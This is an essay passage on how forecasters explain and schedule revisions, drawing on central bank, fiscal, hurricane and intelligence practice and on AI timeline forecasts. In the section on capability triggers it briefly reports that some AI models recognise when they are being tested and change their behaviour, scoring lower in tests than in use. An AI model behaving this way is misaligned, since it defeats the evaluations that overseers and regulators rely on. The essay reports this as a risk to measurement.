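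The formula uses the exchange rate's percentage change over two years and the difference between each other quantity and its normal level. The money market spread is the extra interest that banks pay to borrow from one another. If the inflation forecast rises by 0.4 points and stays there, the formula adds 0.26 × 1.17 × 0.4 = 0.12 points to the rate in the first quarter, and eventually a total of about 0.47 points.

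The terms are added together, so the order of the causes doesn't matter, which is an advantage over the port's model. In March, higher inflation and labour costs pushed the rate up, and higher rates abroad also pushed it up slightly. A stronger krone and lower output pulled it down.

But this list omits the war in the Middle East, which had sharply raised the price of oil. The formula does not include oil, so the war's effect is spread among the other causes. Higher oil prices probably strengthened the krone, which lowered the interest rate, but they also raised prices and wages, which increased it. The breakdown also counts the fall in output as a cause of the revision, although the higher interest rate caused part of that fall.

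In June, Norges Bank (2026) warned that the breakdown shows how changed projections affect the model's rate, "but not what drives the changes". Until March, the bank used a method that traced each change to outside shocks such as oil prices and foreign demand. The December report applied both methods to the same revision, and Norges Bank described them as fundamentally different. A business owner who wants to know whether the war is to blame for a higher rate needs the older method, while the newer one is more useful to an investor who wants to predict how the bank will react to next month's inflation figure.

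Norges Bank's published forecast was higher than its model's in both March and June. The bank shows the two changes on the same chart, so anyone can see how much came from the rate-setting committee. MNI's *Norges Bank Review* (2026), written for people who trade on the bank's decisions, called the difference in March the "judgement factor" and took it as a sign that the committee leaned towards higher rates. Readers will come up with their own reason for any part of a revision that the model doesn't account for, so a forecaster should explain that part first.

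### Separating news from new policies

During the pandemic, the press mistook a new policy for a new forecast when it reported that Ferguson had cut his estimate of deaths. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts of Britain's public finances, has a table that makes this mistake difficult. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October budget, breaks down the change in forecast government borrowing since March. These are three of the years, in billions of pounds:

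| | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March forecast | 115.5 | 96.5 | 63.4 |
| Underlying changes | +11.4 | +8.5 | +13.0 |
| Direct effects of new policies | +7.6 | +3.5 | −4.1 |
| Indirect effects of new policies | −1.3 | +3.5 | +1.4 |
| October forecast | 133.2 | 112.0 | 73.8 |

The last column is out by 0.1 because of rounding. Underlying changes, such as higher interest rates, would have happened without the budget. A policy's direct effect is what it costs or raises, and its indirect effect comes through the economy, for example by changing inflation. The chancellor therefore cannot blame the forecasters for the £7.6 billion that new policies added to this year's borrowing, and the opposition cannot blame the budget for the £11.4 billion of underlying changes.

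The £11.4 billion is the difference between two larger changes. Forecast spending rose by £25.6 billion, mostly because of interest on government debt, while forecast tax and other receipts rose by £14.2 billion, partly because higher inflation also raises wages and profits. Reporting only the difference would make the changes look much smaller than they were.

The OBR's timetable fixes the order in which it accounts for changes. On 18 September it sent the chancellor a final forecast that excluded the new policies, and afterwards it made no material changes except to add them. Policy therefore always comes last, and any interaction between the news and the budget counts as an effect of policy. This order is no more correct than the opposite one, but everyone knows it in advance, so nobody can choose it to suit the result.

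Comparing only two forecasts can also hide a reversal between them. The government aims for a surplus on its day-to-day budget in 2029–30. The forecast surplus fell from £22 billion in November 2025 to £15 billion in October 2026. The OBR breaks the £7 billion fall into four steps. Underlying changes added £8 billion by March, but then took away £11 billion between March and October. Policies announced by March took away £6 billion, and the October budget put back £2 billion.

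The OBR also tells readers how big its revisions usually are. Since the pandemic, the average underlying revision to borrowing in the third year of the forecast has been £18 billion, so the £13 billion in the table for 2029–30 is smaller than usual. Other forecasters could easily publish the same comparison, which would help ministers judge whether a change is routine.

A breakdown addresses doubts about the forecaster's competence more than doubts about its motives. To address doubts about motives, the OBR states that ministers and officials put no pressure on it to change its conclusions, and it publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers, their offices and special advisers. Someone who suspects political interference can check the log even if they don't believe the statement.

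### Explaining a change in words

Hurricane forecasters write a short discussion explaining their reasoning with each new forecast, usually every six hours, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*. They often note how far they have moved the track since the last forecast and which computer models they followed. They can also issue a special discussion if the storm or the warnings change significantly.

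Most people never read the discussion, so the public advisory has a simpler format. Under the National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Forecast Center Products* (2024), the advisory's section on watches and warnings starts with the heading "changes with this advisory", then lists everything in force. A mayor can see at once whether the county's warning has changed, and a specialist can turn to the discussion to find out why the forecast track moved.

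A storm can weaken in the forecast while the warning stays unchanged, because the same instructions allow forecasters to downgrade a warning only when they are highly certain that they won't have to reissue it. A mayor who does not know about this policy may conclude that the forecasters are ignoring their own evidence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees America's spy agencies, requires analysts to explain changes in their judgements. Under its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), they must state whether each major judgement matches earlier published analysis, departs from it or is the first on its subject. The explanation can be short, but it should avoid boilerplate and make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgement. In the port example, the traffic figures are new information and the corrected model is different reasoning.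 Daily reports need to mention only the changes.

The directive also warns analysts against letting earlier judgements unduly constrain them when events warrant a change, which is in effect a rule against forecast smoothing. It also calls on them to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter a judgement.

However, the directive's fixed vocabulary can hide a large revision and draw attention to a tiny one if a president compares only the words. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, and "roughly even chance" covers 45% to 55%. An analyst can therefore raise a forecast from 56% to 79% without changing the word, but has to change it when the forecast goes from 54% to 56%. Analysts could avoid this by giving the old and new percentages whenever they explain a change.

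Directive 203 is good evidence of what a large bureaucracy considers sound practice, but not that presidents trust a revised judgement more when analysts explain the change.

### The AI timelines update of April 2026

The AI Futures Project's April update brought both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. Its web page gives four main reasons and some smaller ones in a footnote:

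| Stated reason | Figures given for the change |
|---|---|
| METR released a new version of its time-horizon data | None |
| METR had tested more models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The time horizon was growing faster than they had thought | Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) |
| An Automated Coder would need a shorter time horizon than Kokotajlo had thought | Requirement at 80% reliability cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) |
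| Minor: time had passed, so AI was already speeding up coding more; Kokotajlo expected slightly faster progress after the Automated Coder | None |

The AI Futures Project gave figures for two of its four main reasons, and those figures describe inputs to the model. It did not work out how many months any of the reasons took off the dates. The first three reasons also overlap, because the project cites METR's new data and the newly tested models as grounds for the faster doubling time. Treating them as separate causes would count the same evidence twice.

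The page also mentions the fast-growing revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year. It's unclear whether the revenue changed the team's dates or just made the team more comfortable with them. The page also mentions AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner than the team did, but the team gave their opinions only a little weight.

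A crude calculation gives some idea of the missing shares for Kokotajlo. Assume that AI can now do two-hour tasks with 80% reliability, that this time horizon doubles at a steady rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. The wait for an Automated Coder would then be:

| | Requirement of 3 years | Requirement of 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 64 months | 55 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 46 months | 40 months |

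Averaged over the two orders, the faster doubling takes about 16 months off the wait and the lower requirement about eight. The total of 24 months is more than the actual revision of about 18 months because the project's own model is more complicated and does not assume steady doubling. The split between the two causes is therefore only a rough guide.

Even so, the split matters to someone deciding how far to trust the revision. METR's measurements support the faster doubling time, although the forecasters chose the exact figures. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so perhaps a third of his revision came from his impression of one model. That could be a good reason to revise, but an official might want to discount it, and would need to know how much it contributed.

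The stated reasons explain Lifland's revision less well than Kokotajlo's. Lifland shortened the doubling time by less, and the page mentions no change in his requirement, yet his date moved at least as far. He started with a longer wait, so the same percentage cut would remove more months, but this may not be the whole explanation.

The project could fill these gaps with fairly little work. Its model is on a public website where visitors can enter their own values, so the project could publish four dates for each forecaster, as in the port example, and add a line for judgement.

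A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update asked for more detail on how sensitive the forecast was to future events. The team listed three kinds of evidence that could change it: a clear acceleration in METR's trend, better studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI coding revenue on track to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. The list is useful, but the first and third would make the forecast date earlier, and the team did not describe any result that would make it later.

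### A one-page revision note

A port's board does not need to see all 64 runs of a model, or even all four. The forecasters can put what it does need on one page:

| Part of the note | What the port's forecasters might write |
|---|---|
| Old and new figures | Median date for a full terminal: 2035 last year, 2033 now. Chance that it will be full by the end of 2030: 10% last year, 20% now. |
| Causes | Faster growth in traffic: −3.5 years. Correction of our double counting: +1.5 years. Judgement: no change. |
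| What did not change | The capacity of the terminal, the definition of "full", and the assumption that no rival port opens. |
| Pending decisions | A second terminal takes five years to build. To have it ready by the median date, the board must sign a contract by 2028 instead of 2030. The land purchase planned for this year makes sense with either date. |
| What would reverse it | If traffic growth falls back to last year's forecast for two years running, expect a date of about 2036 or 2037. |

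The last line uses the corrected model, which gives 2037 with the old traffic data. A forecaster who promised a return to 2035 would be forgetting about the double counting.

The evidence for showing the old and new figures together comes mostly from press coverage. Newspapers misreported the AI timelines in January 2026, when the old medians were hard to find, but two small websites reported them correctly in April. This comparison isn't an experiment, and showing both figures may have a drawback, because people who see both tend to expect the change to continue (the trend effect). The note could add that the next revision may go in either direction, but whether this would help is unknown.

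Stating the cause of a revision has the best experimental support, from John and colleagues' studies of people who changed their answers and McMahon and Rholes's study of a central bank with inaccurate forecasts. Admitting a mistake did not clearly harm the bank, so the port's forecasters should be willing to write that the cause was "our double counting".

These experiments support giving a reason for the change, but none tested a numerical breakdown, so they don't show whether working the reason out to half a year helps. The numbers are mainly for readers who want to check the forecaster's work, such as the board's own analysts.

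The other three parts of the note are based on custom and common sense. The OBR publishes versions of all three. In October it reported that its forecast of medium-term productivity growth had not changed, and that the government was still on course to meet its budget target, with a 56% probability, down from 59% a year earlier. It also estimated that a one-point change in interest rates would raise or lower borrowing by about £16 billion. These facts are useful to a chancellor, but their effect on trust is unknown.

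The part about pending decisions probably matters most to a busy reader, because the size of a revision doesn't determine whether it affects a decision. It is also the part most likely to get a forecaster into trouble. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape their assessments to favour a particular policy, and an official who wanted to delay the terminal could accuse the port's forecasters of lobbying for it. The forecasters can reduce this risk by stating what the board would have to do to meet a given date and letting the board decide whether to meet it.

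### Reasons invented afterwards

Forecasters who explain why they changed a forecast may sincerely give the wrong reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position.

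The AI Futures Project's own history includes candid examples of forecasters who were unsure why their views had changed. Lifland wrote that he had forgotten exactly why his median was down to 2038 by January 2024, but thought it was probably because of faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about Cotra's revision. Kokotajlo credited one of Lifland's arguments for his move to 2028, but added that it had probably persuaded him because his intuitions had already been shaped by events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If so, the argument came after the real cause. These admissions are more informative than a tidy list of reasons, and a revision note should leave room for forecasters to say they are not sure why their forecast changed.

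Precise figures can make the problem worse. A reader of the April update warned that forecasters who try too hard to specify what would change their minds may write whatever is easiest to state precisely instead of what they believe. A breakdown carries the same risk. A forecaster who has come to feel that AI is closer could lower the required time horizon until the model produced a date that felt right, and the breakdown would then attribute the revision to that input instead of to the feeling. Nothing suggests that Kokotajlo did this, but the breakdown would look the same if he had.

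Forecasters can guard against misstating why a forecast changed by saving the inputs behind every published forecast and writing down the reason for each change when they make it, before anyone drafts a public explanation. They should also check whether they already knew the supposed news when they made the last forecast. If they did, the change must have come from their reasoning, and they should say so.

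Forecasters can also check their explanations against outcomes, though this takes longer. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares earlier forecasts with what happened, partly to find persistent errors in its models, methods or judgement. If a forecaster blames new data for every revision but the forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the fault is probably in the model or the judgement.

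## How to prepare users for revisions before they come

Besides explaining revisions afterward in a note, forecasters can tell users in advance when the next forecast will come out and what might change it, so users can decide which of their plans should depend on it.

### When to publish

A forecaster can revise whenever evidence arrives, on fixed dates, or only when the forecast has moved by more than a set amount.

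| Publishing rule | What users gain | What they miss in the meantime | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever evidence arrives | The newest figure | Nothing, but they must work out which changes matter | Urgent ones, such as evacuating a town |
| On fixed dates | A forecast in time for known meetings | All the news since the last date | Yearly budgets and staffing plans |
| Past a threshold | Few interruptions | Every smaller change | Ones that only a large change would alter |

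Fixed dates also give people less reason to suspect the forecaster's motives. A forecast that comes out a week before a vote on an AI law can look like lobbying, unless everyone has known the date for months.

A forecaster can wait to publish without smoothing the forecast, as long as each revision moves all the way to the forecaster's current view. Users who see a sound forecast only once a quarter, or only after it has moved ten points, still can't predict its next change. The squared changes also add up to the same total on average, so a forecaster who publishes less often makes fewer but larger revisions. With a threshold of 20 points instead of ten, the earlier forecast that started at 30% would need about five revisions on average instead of 21, but the published forecast could be almost 20 points away from the forecaster's real view.

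The threshold for revising a published forecast should be the same in both directions. Suppose a forecaster raises the published figure after a five-point rise but lowers it only after a 20-point fall. If the figure hasn't changed for a while, the forecaster's real view is probably below it, and users who work this out will start to discount it.

A forecaster with one main user can set the threshold for publishing a revision to fit that user's decision. If a ministry will hire inspectors once the chance of an event passes 50%, a change from 48% to 52% matters more to it than one from 10% to 30%. The experiments on snow, inflation and health advice did not vary the publishing rule, so nobody has measured which rule preserves the most trust.

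### Two AI schedules

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write for governments, came out in January 2025 and was meant to be yearly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, its chair and two lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), explain why they added an interim update that October. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year. Between January and August, AI's time horizon on software tasks had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. A minister relying on the January report would not have known about these changes. The report mainly summarises evidence, so most of the changes were not forecast revisions, but forecasts can also become outdated before the next scheduled report.

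The second update appeared on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and the next full report on 3 February. The experts thus published three documents in 16 weeks, after more than eight months without any. The first update covered what AI can do and the second covered safeguards, so neither replaced the other. In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio promises to cover the most important developments between full editions, but doesn't say when updates will come or how important a development must be to prompt one, so a reader who hears nothing for three months can't tell whether anything important has happened.

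In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was "tentatively planning" to update its forecasts every quarter. Its next update, labelled "Q2.5", came out four and a half months later, on 16 August. The team had been busy with a post on regulation, changes to its model and *AI 2040*. The delay did little harm because the forecast dates had hardly changed, but in July nobody outside the team could have known that. A one-line notice that the April forecast still stood would have been enough.

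New evidence prompted the team's November update, which came five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic. For most forecasters, the best rule is probably to publish on fixed dates, even if only to confirm the old figure, and between those dates only if something large happens. Hurricane forecasters already do this, with regular forecasts every six hours and special forecasts in between. A small team should choose dates it can keep, since two reliable updates a year are more useful for planning than four that may be late.

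### Saying in advance what would move the forecast

Users can prepare for a revision if they know which observations would change the forecast, in which direction, and by roughly how much. To work this out, a forecaster needs a measure that someone will publish by a known date, and a probability that an event will happen by a fixed date.

In this invented example, a forecaster says in January 2027 there is a 40% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2030. METR will measure the time horizon of the best models again in July. The forecaster imagines 100 possible futures, 40 with automation by the end of 2030 and 60 without, and estimates how fast the time horizon grows until July in each group.

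| Growth in time horizon by July | Futures with automation | Futures without | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than fourfold | 14 | 9 | 14 out of 23, or 61% |
| Twofold to fourfold | 20 | 30 | 20 out of 50, or 40% |
| Less than twofold | 6 | 21 | 6 out of 27, or 22% |

If the time horizon triples, newspapers may report a dramatic advance, but users who have seen the table will know that the forecast stays at 40% because the forecaster already expected growth of about that size.

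The martingale property requires the three new forecasts, weighted by their chances of 23%, 50% and 27%, to average 40%, and they do. It also means that a list of only the evidence that would raise a forecast leaves out results that would lower it. If there is a 23% chance of a result that raises the forecast to 61%, the other results must lower it to 34% on average. The AI Futures Project's list in April had much the same weakness.

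That list included better studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, an item that came close to anticipating METR's November findings. But the team didn't say how far each item might move the forecast dates, so users had little idea that such a study could move them so much.

The forecaster's 100 futures are guesses, so publishing the results as "about 60%, 40% or 20%" would be more honest. Other news will arrive before July. If the time horizon grows fivefold but a shortage of chips halts new data centres, the forecaster might publish 50% and should then explain why this differs from the table. Otherwise, users may take the table as a promise, as Australian borrowers did with the forecast about 2024.

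### Leading with a wide range of dates

A forecaster can also make revisions less surprising by showing from the start how uncertain the date is. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that everyone should hold a broad spread of dates rather than a short or long timeline, because the evidence supports nothing narrower.

Part of the argument against predicting a narrow range of years is that well-informed people disagree. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. The milestones differ, but someone who settles on a narrow range must think that many of these people are almost certainly wrong.

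Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord examines Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts, which had a median of 2030. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own range for transformative AI is even wider, from three to 100 years away, with a median of 2038.

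Ord warns that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, so a forecaster who names one risks being dismissed when it passes. If the forecaster gives the range first, a move in the median from 2030 to 2032 would look like a small adjustment. In the British vaccine experiment, giving a range did not harm first impressions.

A wide range can hide a large revision, though. By November 2026, everyone at the AI Futures Project gave at least a 35% chance that AI would match top experts before 2028. A range of 2027 to 2050 would have fit both that forecast and Kokotajlo's much less urgent one from January. Some officials will also find such a range too vague to use.

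Ord's essay divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. The shares add up to a 28% chance by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. A forecaster could publish two or three probabilities like these alongside the range, so that users can follow them from one update to the next.

### Should short timelines get more weight?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues for giving early dates for AI's arrival more weight in planning than their probability alone would justify. An essay from the newsletter Multiplier summarizes his case in two points. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will be working on the problem, so each person's work matters more. The near future is also easier to prepare for, because we probably know which companies, methods and politicians will be involved.

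The essay turns this into a calculation. It starts with Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then multiplies each share by how much difference one person's work would make in that period:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Planning weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
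| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

With these weights, someone who wants to work on AI policy should skip a two-year master's degree and start now, even if the degree would make each later year 40% more productive. But the multipliers come from an internal survey on a slightly different question and, according to the essay, could be completely wrong. If the first multiplier were 1.5 instead of 3, the weight on the years before 2029 would fall from 44% to 28%.

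*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note that the research organisation Forethought published two months before Ord's essay, disputes that early dates always deserve the extra weight. A longer wait gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought concludes that researchers who can start at once on preventing an AI takeover should concentrate on short timelines. Funders, however, have more influence if AI takes longer, since nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

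In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages and that governments still give short timelines too little attention. But he rejected advice to work only on projects that produce benefits within a year or two, and preferred to have different people specialise in different timelines.

Much of this disagreement is about what to do and doesn't change the probabilities, so forecasters should keep planning advice separate from their probabilities. An official who hears that 44% of planning should assume a date before 2029 may well remember it as a 44% chance of AI by 2029. If the official later learns that the forecaster's probability was much lower, the forecaster will seem to have exaggerated on purpose. The forecaster should publish the probabilities and let users decide how much extra weight to give the early dates.

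### Plans that can survive an update

There is also a case for ignoring most timeline updates. A strategy that has to change whenever a company releases a new model is probably fragile, and should have allowed for better models from the start. People who react to every update may abandon a good project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* calculates the value of an update by comparing how well the best plan under the old beliefs and the best plan under the new ones would do if the new beliefs were used to evaluate both. In an invented example, a foundation can fund a quick project worth 10 units regardless of when AGI arrives, or a slow one worth 16 units if AGI arrives after 2031 and nothing if it arrives earlier.

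| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Expected value of slow project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8 | Slow |
| 30% | 11.2 | Slow |
| 40% | 9.6 | Quick |
| 60% | 6.4 | Quick |

An update from 20% to 30% has no value to the foundation, because the slow project is still better. An update from 30% to 40% reverses the choice but is worth only 0.4 units, because the two projects are almost equally good at 40%. If switching would lose more than that, the foundation should stay with the slow project. An update from 20% to 60% is worth 3.6 units, and ignoring it would be a serious mistake.

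A user can safely ignore many small updates but not a large one. Several small updates in the same direction can add up to a large one, so users should compare each new forecast with the one they based their plan on, which may be several updates old.

### Acting on observations instead of dates

A government can protect a policy from forecast revisions by tying it to something the government will observe. Suppose a minister promises safety inspections of AI companies by 2028 because forecasters expect AI to gain some dangerous ability that year. If the forecast moves to 2030, opponents will ask why the inspections are still necessary. If the law instead requires inspections once AI reaches a stated score on a stated test, the revision changes only the expected start date.

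The government still needs a forecast of how fast AI is improving. Suppose it wants inspectors in place before AI can reliably do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours, and it needs a year to hire them. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold while the government hires, so hiring must start when the horizon reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every three months, it will grow sixteenfold, and hiring must start at 10 hours. The government may therefore have to change its trigger if the estimated pace is revised.

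AI companies have adopted a version of this approach. The second interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models become more capable. These are only intentions, and a company that judges for itself whether its trigger has been met may have a commercial interest in the answer.

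Triggers can fail because the measure is bad. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. A law that relied on such a measure could miss a large increase in speed. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a model might score below the trigger in a test and above it in use. Using several different measures reduces this risk, but the measures are then more likely to disagree.

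A government may also detect the change too late. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tests of public models don't help if a company has a stronger model it hasn't released. Even METR needed weeks of access to internal data to reach its findings about Anthropic.

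Decision-makers can act sooner if doubt about safety is enough to trigger precautions. In 2025 OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. If it had waited for proof, it might have waited until somebody used the model to make one. But a trigger that requires only doubt will sometimes lead to unnecessary precautions, and officials who have seen this happen a few times may stop taking the trigger seriously.

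People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been reached. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5 to 66 hours, was too wide to show whether the model had passed a trigger at 20 hours. The problem is worse when the trigger is vague. Ord compares approaching AGI to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where the mist thickens so gradually that the hikers can't say when they entered it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI, and Ord disagreed. A law requiring inspections "when AGI arrives" would have led to a dispute over whether it had taken effect.

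People can dispute even a precise measure if they don't like the result. When its chosen survey showed no rise in public concern about AI, the AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. So before anyone has a reason to prefer one answer, a law should specify the measure, who will judge it and what happens if the result is uncertain.

### Forewarning people who already expect revisions

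In the forewarning about changing health advice, members of the public were told that good evidence is replaced by better evidence. A ministry's analysts already know this, so the same text would probably help them little. It may help the minister more, because ministers are often no more familiar with forecasting than the public is.

Forewarning is also unlikely to persuade people who have already taken a side. Gretton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read an explanation of why historians might disagree before reading two conflicting accounts. They became more inclined to weigh the evidence, but they still put more trust in the historian who shared their view. An official who already thinks AI forecasters are alarmists may react similarly to a forewarned revision.

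When the health advice stayed the same, the forewarning lowered the authorities' perceived expertise and led people to report taking fewer precautions against the virus. This can matter for AI forecasts too, because although forecasters revise them often, the August 2026 update left its dates nearly unchanged. An official who has heard that the forecast will change also has an excuse to delay a decision until it does.

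A more specific forewarning might avoid these costs. The forecaster with the 40% forecast could write: "We will publish again in July. There is about an even chance that the figure will stay near 40%, a one-in-four chance that it will rise to about 60%, and a one-in-four chance that it will fall to about 20%." Users would then know that the forecast might not change, and analysts would get new information. It is unknown whether this would preserve trust, because the health experiment tested only a general message.

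Gretton and colleagues suggest that one person should give the forewarning and another should announce the change, so that the forewarning looks less like an excuse. For an AI forecast, a government's own scientific adviser could brief ministers before the forecasters publish. The adviser could also tell ministers which decisions should go ahead whatever the next forecast is. A forewarning may still be worthwhile after a revision, since most people in the health experiment already knew that the advice had changed.
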